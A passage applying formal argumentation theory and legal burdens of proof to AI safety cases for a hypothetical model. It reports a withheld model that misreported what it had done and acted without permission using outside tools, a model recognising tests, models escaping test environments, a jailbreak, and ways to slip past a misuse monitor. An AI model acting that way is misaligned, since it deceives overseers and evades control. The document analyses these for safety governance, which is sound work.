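Without R2, nothing attacks P2, so P2 is in and R1 is out. R1 no longer keeps P1 from being in, but R3 still attacks P1. The second pass adds no labels, so the procedure stops with P1, P3 and R3 undecided. The preferred sets are now {P1, P2, P3} and {P2, R3}.

An argument *reinstates* another when it defeats that argument's attacker. R2 reinstated R1 in the original dispute, and P2 now reinstates P1, but only in the testing dispute. If the reviewer also withdrew R3, then P1, P2 and P3 would all be in. An objection can therefore change the status of arguments several steps away, and a reader who looks only at P1's direct attackers will misjudge its status.

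After R2's withdrawal, the company has two live arguments for S against the reviewer's one, but S is still undecided because the procedure does not count arguments or measure how convincing they are. P2 restores P1 as if the reviewer had never raised R1, even though a cautious reader might trust a result less after learning that the first round of tests was flawed. Caminada notes that reinstatement causes problems in some cases. An analyst who wants a restored argument to carry less weight than an unchallenged one has to add numerical strengths to the graph.

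### What ASPIC+ adds

Modgil and Prakken point out that Dung's theory is too abstract to help anyone decide what counts as an argument or an attack. ASPIC+ supplies the missing structure. The user lists the premises, marking each as beyond dispute or open to attack, and the rules of inference, marking each as strict (deductive) or defeasible. Chains of these rules form arguments, and the contents of the arguments determine which attack which. Dung's definitions then determine which arguments survive.

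Walton's schemes fit this system easily. The tutorial treats a scheme as a defeasible rule and its critical questions as pointers to counterarguments. A question about whether a premise is true points to an undermining attack, and a question about exceptions points to an undercutting one. An opponent can attack an open premise, a defeasible step or the conclusion of a defeasible step, but cannot directly attack a strict step or its conclusion.

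ASPIC+ also lets the user rank arguments by strength. A rebutting or undermining attack fails if its target ranks strictly higher than the attacker. If the decision-maker considers P3 stronger than R3, R3's attack on P3 fails and P3's attack on R3 succeeds, so P3 is in, R3 is out, and S follows even though the company lost the dispute about testing. If the decision-maker ranks R3 higher, the verdict is that the risk is unacceptable. The ranking might come from evidence about how closely M resembles its predecessor, or from people's values. A rule about the burden of proof could break the tie without any ranking.

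R1 defeats P1 under any ranking, because undercutting attacks always succeed in ASPIC+. This is reasonable for R1, since withholding tools is a serious flaw in a test of what users could do. It is less reasonable for R2, which needs more support than R1. An unanswered undercutting attack has the same effect whether it is weak or strong, so once the reviewer puts forward R2 as one, P2 is out until the company attacks R2.

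Whole arguments are usually ranked by their parts, and the tutorial's two methods for doing this can give opposite verdicts. In its example, a professor snores in a university library. Snoring counts as misbehaviour, and the library may exclude people who misbehave, but it may not exclude professors. The exclusion rule ranks above the rule protecting professors, which ranks above the rule that snoring is misbehaviour. The premise that the person snores ranks below the premise that the person is a professor. The *last-link* method compares only the last defeasible rule in each argument, so the library may exclude the professor. The *weakest-link* method considers all the uncertain parts, and the doubtful rule about snoring weakens the case for exclusion enough that the professor may stay.

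Last-link seems right for the library example, because the conflict is between the two rules about access. Weakest-link seems better for another example in the tutorial, which has the same structure and ranking. Someone born in Scotland is presumably Scottish and so presumably likes whisky, while someone who loves fitness presumably does not, and doubt about the early steps should weaken the conclusion. Some writers therefore recommend last-link for legal and other normative reasoning and weakest-link for reasoning about facts. "Releasing M poses acceptable cyber risk" is partly a factual claim about what would happen and partly a normative judgement about what is tolerable, so two analysts could agree on the rank of every premise and rule and still disagree about S because one uses last-link and the other weakest-link.

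The ranking also creates a problem for authors who follow the advice to make each step of a safety case as deductive as possible. Suppose the company rewrites P1 with an extra premise, that the tests would have revealed any dangerous skill, and presents the inference as strict. R1 can no longer undercut the inference, so it has to undermine the new premise, and an undermining attack can fail. Under the last-link method, any argument with a defeasible step ranks below one that has none. R1 contains a defeasible step and a bare premise does not, so the company's unsupported assertion would defeat the reviewer's evidence. An analyst can avoid this by requiring the company to argue for the premise. That argument would almost certainly contain a defeasible step, so the ranking would then compare two arguments that both have one.

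A badly chosen set of rules can lead the system to accept a contradiction. In another of the tutorial's examples, a man is presumably married because he wears a ring, and presumably a bachelor because he is a party animal. If the author includes the strict rule that married people are not bachelors but omits the equivalent rule that bachelors are not married, then under some rankings both "he is a bachelor" and "he is not a bachelor" survive. Including both rules prevents this. The tutorial lists the conditions that guarantee the surviving conclusions are consistent, and an author who formalises a safety case should check them before relying on the output.

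### Trees, standoffs and shared evidence

People usually draw safety cases and debates as trees. In a tree of objections, each argument attacks only the one above it, so there are no cycles. Dung proved that a framework with no endless chain of attacks has exactly one preferred set, which is also the grounded set. That set attacks every argument outside it, so every argument in a finite tree of objections is either accepted or rejected.

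Drawing one argument as the final reply to another produces a winner even when the two attack each other. If an analyst draws P3 with R3 as the reply, R3 is in and P3 is out. If the analyst starts with R3 and draws P3 as the reply, P3 is in and R3 is out. The reply wins both times, although neither argument has changed. A graph with arrows in both directions between them leaves both undecided.

Trees also hide shared evidence, which is common in safety cases. Suppose the same red team designed both the tests behind P1 and the attack attempts the company used to measure the monitor in P3. The reviewer argues in R4 that this team had no experience of real attacks, and the company has no answer. In a tree, the company has to show the team's competence twice, once under the testing argument and once under the monitoring argument. A reviewer who attaches R4 only to the testing branch changes nothing,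 because P1 was already out.

In ASPIC+, an attack on any part of an argument also attacks every larger argument that contains that part. R4 therefore attacks both P1 and P3. If both attacks succeed, R3 has no undefeated attackers left, and the verdict changes from undecided to unacceptable. P3 depended on the same people as the first line of defence, although the tree made it look independent. A decision-maker should check which evidence appears under more than one branch, because an objection to one such piece may matter more than several objections to evidence that supports only one claim.

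### The choice of semantics

A *semantics* is a rule for selecting the surviving arguments. Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin review eleven of them, including grounded and preferred, in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*. An analyst has to choose one, and the choice can determine the verdict.

Suppose the company offers two explanations for the predecessor's incident. E1 is that an operator had switched the monitor off, and E2 is that the monitor was on but had a bug that engineers have since fixed. They cannot both be true, so E1 and E2 attack each other. Each also attacks R3, because on either explanation the incident is weak evidence of how the repaired monitor will work with M. E1, E2, R3 and P3 are all undecided under grounded semantics, and so is S. But the two preferred sets are now {R1, R2, E1, P3} and {R1, R2, E2, P3}. P3 is in both, so an analyst who accepts whatever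 belongs to every preferred set will accept S.

The company could defend using preferred semantics by saying that R3 fails whichever explanation is correct. This is good reasoning if at least one of the explanations must be true, but the graph contains no argument that one must be. Both could be wrong, since the monitor may have been on and working as designed, and failed anyway. Until the company has ruled that out, the grounded result is more sensible. If it can show that E1 and E2 are the only possibilities, it should add that as a separate argument so that the reviewer can challenge it.

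Semantics also differ over cycles with an odd number of arguments. In Caminada's example, Bert says that Ernie is unreliable, Ernie says that Elmo is unreliable, and Elmo says that Bert is unreliable. None of the three arguments can consistently be labelled in or out, so all three are undecided under both grounded and preferred semantics. *Stable* semantics allows no undecided arguments, so it gives no solution. CF2, a newer semantics, gives three solutions, each accepting one of the arguments. Caminada objects that a person who defends any one of them under questioning ends up having to reject it. A regulator would face the same problem if three auditors disputed each other's competence in this way.

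Grounded semantics is a reasonable default for a safety decision because every argument in the grounded set also belongs to every preferred set. However, accepting arguments cautiously does not guarantee a cautious decision about risk. Grounded semantics treats the company's arguments and the reviewer's the same way, so it may leave a serious warning undecided. Whether the company may release a model while a warning is undecided depends on who has the burden of proof.

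### Computing the answer for larger graphs

Each pass of the grounded procedure except the last labels at least one new argument, so a graph of *n* arguments takes at most *n* + 1 passes. A computer can process thousands of arguments almost immediately.

Preferred semantics can be much harder to compute. Six arguments form only 64 possible sets, which an analyst could check by hand, but fifty form more than a thousand trillion. Dvořák and Dunne, in *Computational Problems in Formal Argumentation and their Complexity*, explain the difficulty using NP, a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. Deciding whether an argument belongs to at least one preferred set is an NP problem. An admissible set containing the argument is enough to show that it does, because every admissible set is part of some preferred set. The same question about stable sets is among the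 hardest problems in NP, for which nobody has found an efficient general method.

Deciding whether an argument belongs to every preferred set is harder still. P3 passed this test once the company had added E1 and E2. Dvorak, Jarvisalo and colleagues (2014) place the problem on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a ranking of problems by difficulty in which NP is on the first level. Showing that the answer is no requires a preferred set without the argument, but even checking that a set is preferred may be hard, because it means ruling out every larger admissible set.

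These results are for the worst cases, and a real dispute may be much easier to compute. Dvořák, Pichler and Woltran (2011) report that many of these problems can be solved in linear time when the graph has bounded tree-width, which roughly means that it is close to being a tree. A safety case with a few standoffs and some shared evidence may well meet this condition. For most safety cases, analysts will probably spend far more time deciding what the arguments and attacks are than the computer will spend computing the verdict.

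### How the reading of one sentence can change the verdict

Companies and reviewers write prose, which an analyst has to turn into separate arguments. Taken literally, R3 ("a predecessor caused an incident under the same monitor, so not S") rebuts P1 and P3. But the reviewer might have meant only that the incident shows the monitor to be unreliable, so that P3 gives no reason to accept S. On that reading, R3 undercuts P3 without implying anything about whether the risk is acceptable. An analyst might also decide that the reviewer meant both and draw two arguments.

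| Reading of R3 | In | Out | Undecided | Result for S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It rebuts P1 and P3 | R1, R2 | P1, P2 | P3, R3 | Undecided |
| It undercuts P3 | R1, R2, R3 | P1, P2, P3 | None | No surviving argument for or against |
| It does both, as two arguments | R1, R2, both versions of R3 | P1, P2, P3 | None | Rejected |

If the reviewer's sentence is read literally, as a rebuttal claiming that the risk is unacceptable, the result is a standoff. If it is read as an undercutting attack, it makes a weaker claim but defeats P3, because P3 contains no answer to the charge that the monitor is unreliable. If both versions are on the graph, the undercutting version puts P3 out and R1 has already put P1 out, so the rebutting version has no live attackers. The same incident therefore produces three different results under the same semantics, depending on how the analyst divides up a sentence.

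The third result may be right, even if it looks like a trick. The reviewer is entitled to both arguments if the incident both discredits the monitor and is evidence of danger. Both arguments depend on the resemblance between M and its predecessor, so the company could attack them together by arguing that the two models behave differently. The analyst should ask the reviewer which claim they intended rather than guess, and should show both sides the graph before computing anything.

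Running the procedure on every plausible reading of R3 also shows which verdicts depend on the interpretation. P1 is out in all three rows of the table, so the company cannot save its testing argument by disputing how R3 is read. The status of P3 does depend on the reading, so a decision-maker has reason to spend the next meeting on the incident and the monitor.

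## Burdens of proof and standards of proof

If R3 is read literally, the grounded labelling leaves S undecided, but the company must still either release M or hold it back. Courts face the same problem when the evidence is evenly balanced, and they have rules for resolving it. The burden of proof is one side's duty to establish a claim, and that side loses if the claim stays undecided. A proof standard sets how strong the arguments for a claim must be, given those against it, before a decision-maker accepts it.

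### Persuasion, production and tactics

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for at least two duties. The side with the burden of persuasion loses an issue if it has not convinced the decision-maker by the end of the proceedings. The side with the burden of production can lose earlier, if it offers no evidence worth considering. In a jury trial, the judge then rules against it without asking the jury. *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007) cites the American jurist John Henry Wigmore for the view that the burden of production can shift from one side to the other but the burden of persuasion never does.

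In their work on legal proof, Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor add a tactical burden, which falls on whichever side would lose if the argument stopped now. That side has a practical reason to say more, but no rule assigns it the burden. On their account, rules fix in advance who must persuade and who must produce evidence on each issue, and only the tactical burden moves back and forth. Their disagreement with Wigmore is partly about words. A party that faces strong evidence has to answer it or lose, and one can describe that as either a new duty to produce evidence or a tactical necessity.

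Suppose the company has the burden of persuasion for S. If the dispute ended before anyone argued, the company would lose. If it ended after P1, the reviewer would lose, and if it ended after R1, the company would. The tactical burden shifts with every argument and rests with the company after R3, while the burden of persuasion stays with the company throughout. After P2, the company might say that the burden is now on its critics. That is correct if it means that the critics need to reply, but not if it means that a draw would count in the company's favour.

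### Premises that need evidence and premises that do not

Gordon and colleagues built Carneades, a formal model and a computer program, because they thought that most logical theories of argument ignored the procedure in which people argue. Carneades keeps a record of whether the parties have merely stated a claim or have questioned it, and whether a decision-maker has accepted or rejected it. Each argument is for or against a conclusion and can have three types of premise:

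- An *ordinary premise* needs support from the start, even if nobody objects to it.
- An *assumption* holds until somebody questions it, and then needs support from the side that relies on it.
- An *exception* is a circumstance in which the argument fails. It has no effect until there is enough support for it, which the other side normally has to supply.

Once the decision-maker accepts or rejects a claim, that decision determines whether a premise containing the claim holds, for all three types of premise. An argument is *applicable* if all its premises hold. An exception holds if the claim in it has not met its proof standard.

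Dutch civil law illustrates the first type. A plaintiff argues that a contract exists because he made an offer and the defendant accepted it. The reasoning is sound, but he must support both facts with evidence even if the defendant has not replied. Once he has produced witnesses, the court can accept the plaintiff's claims if the defendant still does not reply.

These types also settle an old disagreement about whether asking a critical question is enough to suspend an argument or whether the opponent must also give evidence. Gordon and colleagues allow for both by treating some questions as assumptions and others as exceptions. In their version of the argument from expert opinion, the expert's credibility and the existence of supporting evidence are assumptions, so an opponent need only ask about them. Unreliability and disagreement with other experts are exceptions, which the opponent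 must support with evidence, because it is easier to produce an instance of unreliable behaviour than to prove that none has occurred. They call the choice between assumption and exception a policy issue that depends on the field, and generally give the burden of production to the side with better access to the evidence.

That principle gives a different result when the expert is a company's own red team. The company has the records of what the team missed last time, and an outside reviewer probably does not. A safety case should therefore treat the team's reliability as an assumption, which the company has to support as soon as the reviewer questions it.

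The same choice arises for both of the reviewer's objections to testing. The company knows which tools the evaluators gave M, so the reviewer should be able to raise R1 without evidence, and the company should then have to show that the tools were adequate. R2 is harder to classify. If M's recognition of the test is an exception, the reviewer has to show that M recognised it, probably using transcripts that the company controls. If "M did as well as it could" is an assumption, the reviewer can suspend P2 by asking whether M did. Treating R2 as an exception makes it easy for a company to leave a serious problem unexamined, while treating it as a challenge to an assumption lets a critic hold up any test result without offering evidence. A sensible compromise is to treat it as an exception but require the company to hand over the transcripts.

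### A murder trial with a tie in it

Gordon and colleagues show how the burdens work together by reusing a murder trial from Prakken and Sartor. Under the California Penal Code, murder is unlawful killing with malice, and self-defence is an exception. The trial then runs as follows:

1. The prosecution provides evidence of the killing and of malice, which the defence accepts. It has met its burden of production, and the murder charge stands for now.
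2. The defence calls a witness who testifies that the victim attacked the defendant with a knife. This meets the defence's burden of production for self-defence, and the murder charge no longer stands.
3. The prosecution calls a second witness, who testifies that the defendant had time to run away.

Suppose the two witnesses are equally convincing. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has the burden of persuasion even on self-defence, once the defence has raised it, so if there is a tie, the claim of self-defence stands and the murder charge fails. In a civil case about the same killing, the defendant would have the burden of persuasion on self-defence, so he would lose a tie. Gordon and colleagues mention O. J. Simpson, who won his criminal trial and lost the later civil case. His two cases also had different standards of proof, so they don't isolate the effect of the burden. In the invented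 trial, the arguments are identical and the burden alone changes the result.

The example also shows that one side may have to raise an issue while the other has to win it. A regulator could divide the burdens for R3 in the same way. The reviewer would have to produce evidence that the predecessor caused an incident, and the company would then have to persuade the regulator that the incident does not make the risk from M unacceptable.

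### Cycles, and what happens to a disputed warning

The original version of Carneades works only if the argument graph has no cycles. The standoff between P3 and R3 still meets this condition, because it becomes one argument for S and one against it. The model cannot represent two auditors whose reports each contain evidence that the other is unreliable, because each report is then an exception to the other, which creates a cycle.

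Gerhard Brewka and Thomas Gordon removed the restriction to acyclic graphs in *Carneades and Abstract Dialectical Frameworks* (2010). They translated Carneades into a more general kind of graph, in which each node has its own acceptance condition, a rule that determines whether to accept the node given the status of the nodes linked to it. A claim's condition can be a proof standard, and an argument's condition can be that its premises hold. Like Dung's frameworks, these graphs have semantics that work with cycles. Gordon and colleagues proved that the acyclic version of Carneades always gives exactly one answer for each claim, but a graph with two auditors who discredit each other may have several solutions, so the analyst again has to choose a semantics.

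Even without cycles, Carneades can differ sharply from the grounded labelling. R3 has the premise that the incident happened under the same monitor. Suppose the reviewer produces a log suggesting that it did, the company offers an engineer's statement that the monitor was an older version, and the two are equally convincing. In the grounded labelling, the premise is undecided, which leaves R3 and P3 undecided too. In Carneades, if the reviewer has to show that the stronger evidence favours the premise, the premise fails and R3 is inapplicable. S then has an argument for it and none against it.

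Some logicians find this result wrong, because a doubtful premise weakens an argument but should not stop it from counting against the opposing argument. Gordon and colleagues reply that the premise's status is not in doubt, because someone decided that its proponent must prove it and the proponent did not. This describes the procedure fairly, but it also shows that much depends on who is given the burden, a decision that may look like a technicality. A regulator who puts the burden for S on the company, and then routinely puts the burden for each factual premise of a warning on the reviewer, will discard many warnings that have a fair chance of being true. The regulator can avoid this by requiring the company to disprove such a premise once the reviewer has produced some evidence for it, as the prosecution had to disprove self-defence.

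### Standards as formulas

The 2007 model has three proof standards. A claim meets *scintilla of evidence* if at least one applicable argument supports it. It meets *best argument* if some applicable argument for it has priority over every applicable argument against it. It meets *dialectical validity* if at least one applicable argument supports it and none opposes it. Gordon and colleagues do not claim that any of the three adequately models a legal standard.

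Gordon and Walton replaced the ranking with numbers in *Proof Burdens and Standards* (2009), where an audience gives each argument a weight between 0 and 1. Let *a* be the weight of the strongest applicable argument for a claim and *b* the weight of the strongest one against it, or 0 if there is none. Somebody has to choose the thresholds α, β and γ. Suppose P3 has a weight of 0.7, R3 has a weight of 0.5 and β is 0.3, leaving aside how anyone would arrive at the weights. P1 is inapplicable because R1 has defeated it.

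| Standard | A claim meets it if | Does S meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | at least one applicable argument supports it | Yes: P3 does |
| Preponderance of the evidence | at least one applicable argument supports it, and *a* > *b* | Yes: 0.7 > 0.5 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | it meets preponderance, *a* > α, and *a* − *b* > β | No: the margin is 0.2 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | it meets clear and convincing evidence, and *b* < γ | No: it fails the standard above |
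| Dialectical validity | at least one applicable argument supports it and none opposes it | No: R3 opposes it |

The scintilla-of-evidence standard is too weak to justify a release. P3 meets it for S and R3 meets it for the opposite claim, so a decision-maker who used it would have to accept both claims. The standard is useful mainly for the burden of production, which concerns only whether an issue deserves attention.

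The formulas use only the weight of the strongest argument and do not add weights together. If the company revived P1 and gave it a weight of 0.6, *a* would still be 0.7 and nothing in the table would change. If P1 had a weight of 0.85, the margin over R3 would rise to 0.35 and S would meet the clear-and-convincing standard, provided that α is below 0.85. This rule prevents a company from winning by repeating one point in several forms. But two independent safeguards may together justify more confidence than either does alone, and the company gets no credit for the second unless it combines them in a single argument.

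Dialectical validity is the strictest standard in the 2007 model, but when arguments have weights, a weak argument can meet it as long as nobody objects. If P3 had a weight of only 0.2 and there were no reviewer, S would meet dialectical validity but fail the clear-and-convincing standard, because the margin would be less than 0.3. A company that faces no opposing case can therefore satisfy a rule against unanswered objections with a weak argument, so the rule protects the public only when someone has the time, access and skill to object.

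### How the burden decides a tie

Suppose that P3 and R3 both have a weight of 0.6. Neither S nor its negation meets the preponderance standard, since neither side has the stronger argument. If the company has to establish S, it has failed and may not release M, but if the reviewer has to establish that the risk is unacceptable, the company may release it. The result is the same if nobody assigns weights and the decision-maker relies on the grounded labelling.

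Exact ties are rare, but a demanding standard has the same effect over a wide range of weights. The next table assumes that α is low enough not to matter.

| Weight of P3 | Weight of R3 | Standard | If the company must establish S | If the reviewer must establish the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | Preponderance | No release | Release |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | Preponderance | Release | Release |
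| 0.7 | 0.5 | Clear and convincing | No release | Release |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | Preponderance | No release | No release |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | Clear and convincing | No release | Release |

In the last row, the reviewer has the better argument, but the company may still release M if the reviewer bears the burden of proof, because the reviewer's lead of 0.2 is less than the required 0.3. A high standard of proof makes it harder for whichever side bears the burden to win, so it guards against the release of dangerous models only if the developer bears it. A proposal that regulators demand "clear and convincing evidence" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who must supply that evidence.

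The burden of proof also determines what kind of opposing case is worth writing. If R1 and R2 had been the reviewer's only arguments and P1 the company's only argument for S, this counter-case would have been enough to stop the release as long as the company bore the burden. If the reviewer had borne it, they would have had to write a risk case instead.

### Who should bear the burden for AI

Buhl and colleagues hold that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. A good reason to agree is that the developer has the training records, the test transcripts and the model without its safeguards, and decides how much of this outsiders see. If outsiders had to prove danger, the developer could improve its position by showing them less. Requiring the developer to prove safety weakens this incentive, because gaps in the evidence then count against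 it. Another reason to place the burden on the developer is that it creates the risk and collects most of the profit.

A 2026 case suggests what can happen when objectors carry the burden of proof in practice. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Straits Times, describes two employees who warned top executives months before OpenAI's models escaped from their test environments and attacked other organisations. Executives told them that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models would come out on time. The employees had given a reason for doubt, but they needed to show more to change the schedule. This is one episode, which reporters chose because the warnings turned out to be well founded, and nobody has counted the warnings that were mistaken.

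A company can object that a burden of proof placed on developers may be impossible to meet. Since no red team will find every route to harm, a company that had to exclude them all could never release anything. A critic could also keep asking new questions that take almost no effort to ask but a month of testing each to answer. Both objections are serious if the standard of proof is dialectical validity and every critical question is an assumption. They are much weaker if the standard allows some opposing evidence and the critic must support at least some objections.

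The drawbacks of delay are harder to dismiss. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that stricter security requirements caused significant costs and delays to OpenAI's frontier research, and that monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered. A significant number of workloads were still paused in August. OpenAI gave priority to moving safety and alignment work into the secured environments, which suggests that delay can hold up safety research as well as capabilities research. Users also go without any benefits the model would have provided during the delay.

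Delay also hurts a careful company more than a careless one. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says that it paused training even though this hurt its competitive position and it did not know whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, conclude that the industry needs common standards, and propose that companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to exceed a set level of capability. So at least one leading developer accepts a version of the burden in principle, if its rivals bear it too. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published values for its suggested measure of capability, because they come from its internal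 code.

Critics disagree about how much a developer should have to guarantee. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes Sean Heelan, who thinks a laboratory should train a model by reinforcement learning (rewarding it for successful behaviour) only if the laboratory can guarantee not to interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses. Heelan says that if this is difficult, it is the laboratory's problem. In reply, thezvi accepts some expected interference if the laboratory can easily pay for the damage and does, but considers unbounded damage a very different situation.

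Much of the argument from delay is about the standard of proof more than the burden. At weights of 0.7 and 0.5, a regulator who thinks waiting does harm could lower the required margin from 0.3 to 0.1, and S would pass with the burden still on the company. Moving the burden to the reviewer would also allow the release, but it would allow releases even when nobody had offered any evidence of safety. That may be tolerable for a product whose faults are small and easy to correct, but it is a poor rule for a model that might cause a catastrophe, particularly when the people best placed to look for evidence of danger work for the company that wants to release it.

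### Claude Fable 5 and the narrow jailbreak

In June 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 came under a restriction over a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. This is an undercutting attack, because Anthropic conceded that the jailbreak worked but disputed the inference from "someone got past the safeguards in this way" to "the safeguards are inadequate".

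The strength of the reply depends on which side had the burden of proof. If Anthropic had to show that its safeguards were adequate, it had to support its claim that the jailbreak was narrow, for example by trying many variations and reporting how few worked. If those who wanted the restriction had to show an unacceptable risk, they needed evidence that the jailbreak worked more widely, or that even the narrow version gave users something seriously dangerous. "Narrow" describes the range of requests that get through, not how much harm one of them could do.

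The standard of proof matters as much as the burden of proof. One working jailbreak is at least a scintilla of evidence against the safeguards, and under dialectical validity it would be enough to block a release until the company had answered it. Almost any model would fail this standard, because determined users usually find some way past the safeguards. By calling the jailbreak narrow, Anthropic was in effect arguing for a standard that compares the weight of the evidence on each side. That is reasonable to argue for, but the company's own description of the jailbreak cannot establish how much weight the jailbreak should have.

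### Who may veto a training run at OpenAI

On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines that would require developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This puts the burden of production on the team that wants to train. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines do not cover model release, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, so satisfying them for a training run does not yet establish anything like S.

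The training team also bears the burden of persuasion, and it has to convince several people. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers should review the safety case and that each should be able to veto the training run. It names the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of a run would be accountable for its safety case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews.

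Giving several reviewers a veto raises the standard of proof only to the extent that they judge independently. If three managers each spot a given fault 60% of the time and judge independently, at least one will spot it about 94% of the time. If all three read the same document and rely on the same tests, the figure could stay close to 60%. All three also work for the company. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff, so that the vetoes are not all at one level of management.

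Some of the smaller rules assign burdens more precisely than the main one. Under these rules, developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and should set thresholds that block a run. In the invented dispute, the reviewer would then not have to prove R2, because the company would have to measure the problem. The run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within the time limit. Help Net Security describes a similar rule from August, under which staff who receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alert meets the burden of production, the team then has the burden of persuasion, and the run stops if the question remains unresolved, a default that few published AI safety rules state as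 clearly.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a qualitative standard for releases. The company does not deploy a model with High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The burden of proof is on those who want to release the model, but the same side also decides what counts as "sufficiently" and whether it has met the burden.

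An internal procedure of this kind needs employees who are willing to produce evidence against a run. The guidelines provide for written dissents, in which staff imagine how the run might go wrong. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, say that their dismissal has left former colleagues afraid to speak. All three worked on safety or alignment, and Wang had co-led the safety-case programme. They are in a dispute with their former employer, but their concern applies to any company. If dissent is risky for employees, a safety case may meet a high standard only because they withheld their arguments against it.

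### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship model GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal in an interview quoted by thezvi that the new model had become less honest with users about what it had and had not done. She said it was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

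Given these findings, no one could argue for releasing GPT-6.1 Astra by comparing it with the previous model. The findings do not show that it would have caused severe harm, but OpenAI did not require anyone to show that before withholding it. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes OpenAI holding back models like this one when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. On that description, those who wanted to release the model had the burden of proof, and evidence of a decline was enough to stop them.

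Altman, however, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, saying the model would not have been good for users. A company needs no rule about burdens of proof to withhold a product that customers would dislike, and a model that misreports its own actions is a bad product as well as a worrying one. The decision is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI would act if a model were popular, profitable and no worse than its predecessor on any test, but an outside reviewer raised an objection that the company could neither confirm nor refute.

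## Objections in safety engineering and the demand that none remain

A burden of proof determines which side loses when an objection stays unresolved. Safety engineers usually also want someone to investigate the objection, record the outcome, and change the system or the argument if the objection was right. They call such an objection a defeater, a term they took from Pollock, and treat it much like a hazard in the system itself. Most of their methods use neither Dung's graphs nor Walton's schemes.

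### Counting the doubts that remain

In 1620 Francis Bacon proposed that scientists establish a theory by refuting the reasons why it might be false. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein turned this idea into eliminative argumentation, which Bloomfield and Rushby describe alongside their own method in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022). Someone using eliminative argumentation starts from the claim that the system is unsafe, breaks it down into specific ways it could be true, and tries to refute each one, gaining confidence in the system as these doubts are eliminated.

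P3 is the company's argument that its misuse monitor blocks attack attempts. Someone might doubt it because users could split an attack into innocent-looking requests, write in a language the monitor handles badly, attack while an operator has the monitor switched off, or finish before it reacts. If the company resolves three of these four doubts, it records 3|4, which Goodenough and his colleagues call a Baconian probability. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that the measure does not define how much confidence each resolved doubt adds.

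The pair of numbers is easy to misread as a fraction. A score of 9|12 is the same fraction as 3|4 but leaves three doubts open instead of one, and a single open doubt may matter more than all the others together. The score also gets worse, from 3|4 to 3|5, when someone thinks of a fifth doubt, even though the company now knows more. A company that wants a good score therefore has a reason to stop looking for doubts or to pad the list. Bloomfield and Rushby mention padding, which involves adding trivially different defeaters and resolving them all. They still think the method can be effective when used carefully, and cite engineers who report using it successfully on real systems.

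Refuting every reason for thinking a system unsafe shows that it is "not unsafe", which in classical logic means that it is safe. But nobody can know that the list of hazards is complete, so as Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge, a safety case's author is saying only that they know of no circumstances in which the system is unsafe. This is an argument from negative evidence, and its strength depends on how thorough the search for hazards was.

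### A stopped clock and a strict criterion

Assurance 2.0 replaces the count with a condition for when to stop. *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) takes this condition from the philosophy of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a reason is good enough for knowledge only if it is indefeasible, meaning that no further fact would undermine it. For example, Alice believes that it is two o'clock because she sees a clock that reads two o'clock. Her belief is true, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier, so she does not seem to know the time. On this view, she lacks knowledge because the fact that the clock has stopped undermines her reason.

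The definition has to require only that no *undefeated* defeater remains, because a defeater can itself be defeated. Suppose witnesses see Tom Grabit steal a library book. His mother says that he is away and that the thief is his identical twin, which would defeat the witnesses' evidence, but she has dementia and there is no twin. Philosophers still argue about the regress that defeaters of defeaters seem to create. Rushby leaves that argument aside and keeps a practical version, in which a safety case is indefeasible when there is no new information that would change the verdict or, "more realistically, we cannot imagine any".

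Bloomfield and Rushby assess a safety case from three perspectives. The positive perspective covers how well the evidence and reasoning support the top-level claim. The negative perspective covers the defeaters people have raised and what became of them. The third covers residual doubts, which are defeaters left unresolved and accepted as known risks. In a later article, *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they count four perspectives because they list logical soundness and probability separately.

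A safety case can be indefeasible without establishing certainty. For example, engineers may design a system to survive two simultaneous faults because experience suggests that this is enough, even though a third could still occur. Their case can be indefeasible only if they considered that possibility and consciously decided to accept it.

### The life of one defeater

Suppose a member of the company's own safety team reads the transcripts of the rerun and has a vague doubt about them. She investigates and finds that M recognised the rerun as a test, so its failures there show little. This objection is R2, now in the form of a defeater attached to the step from the rerun to the claim that M lacks the dangerous skills.

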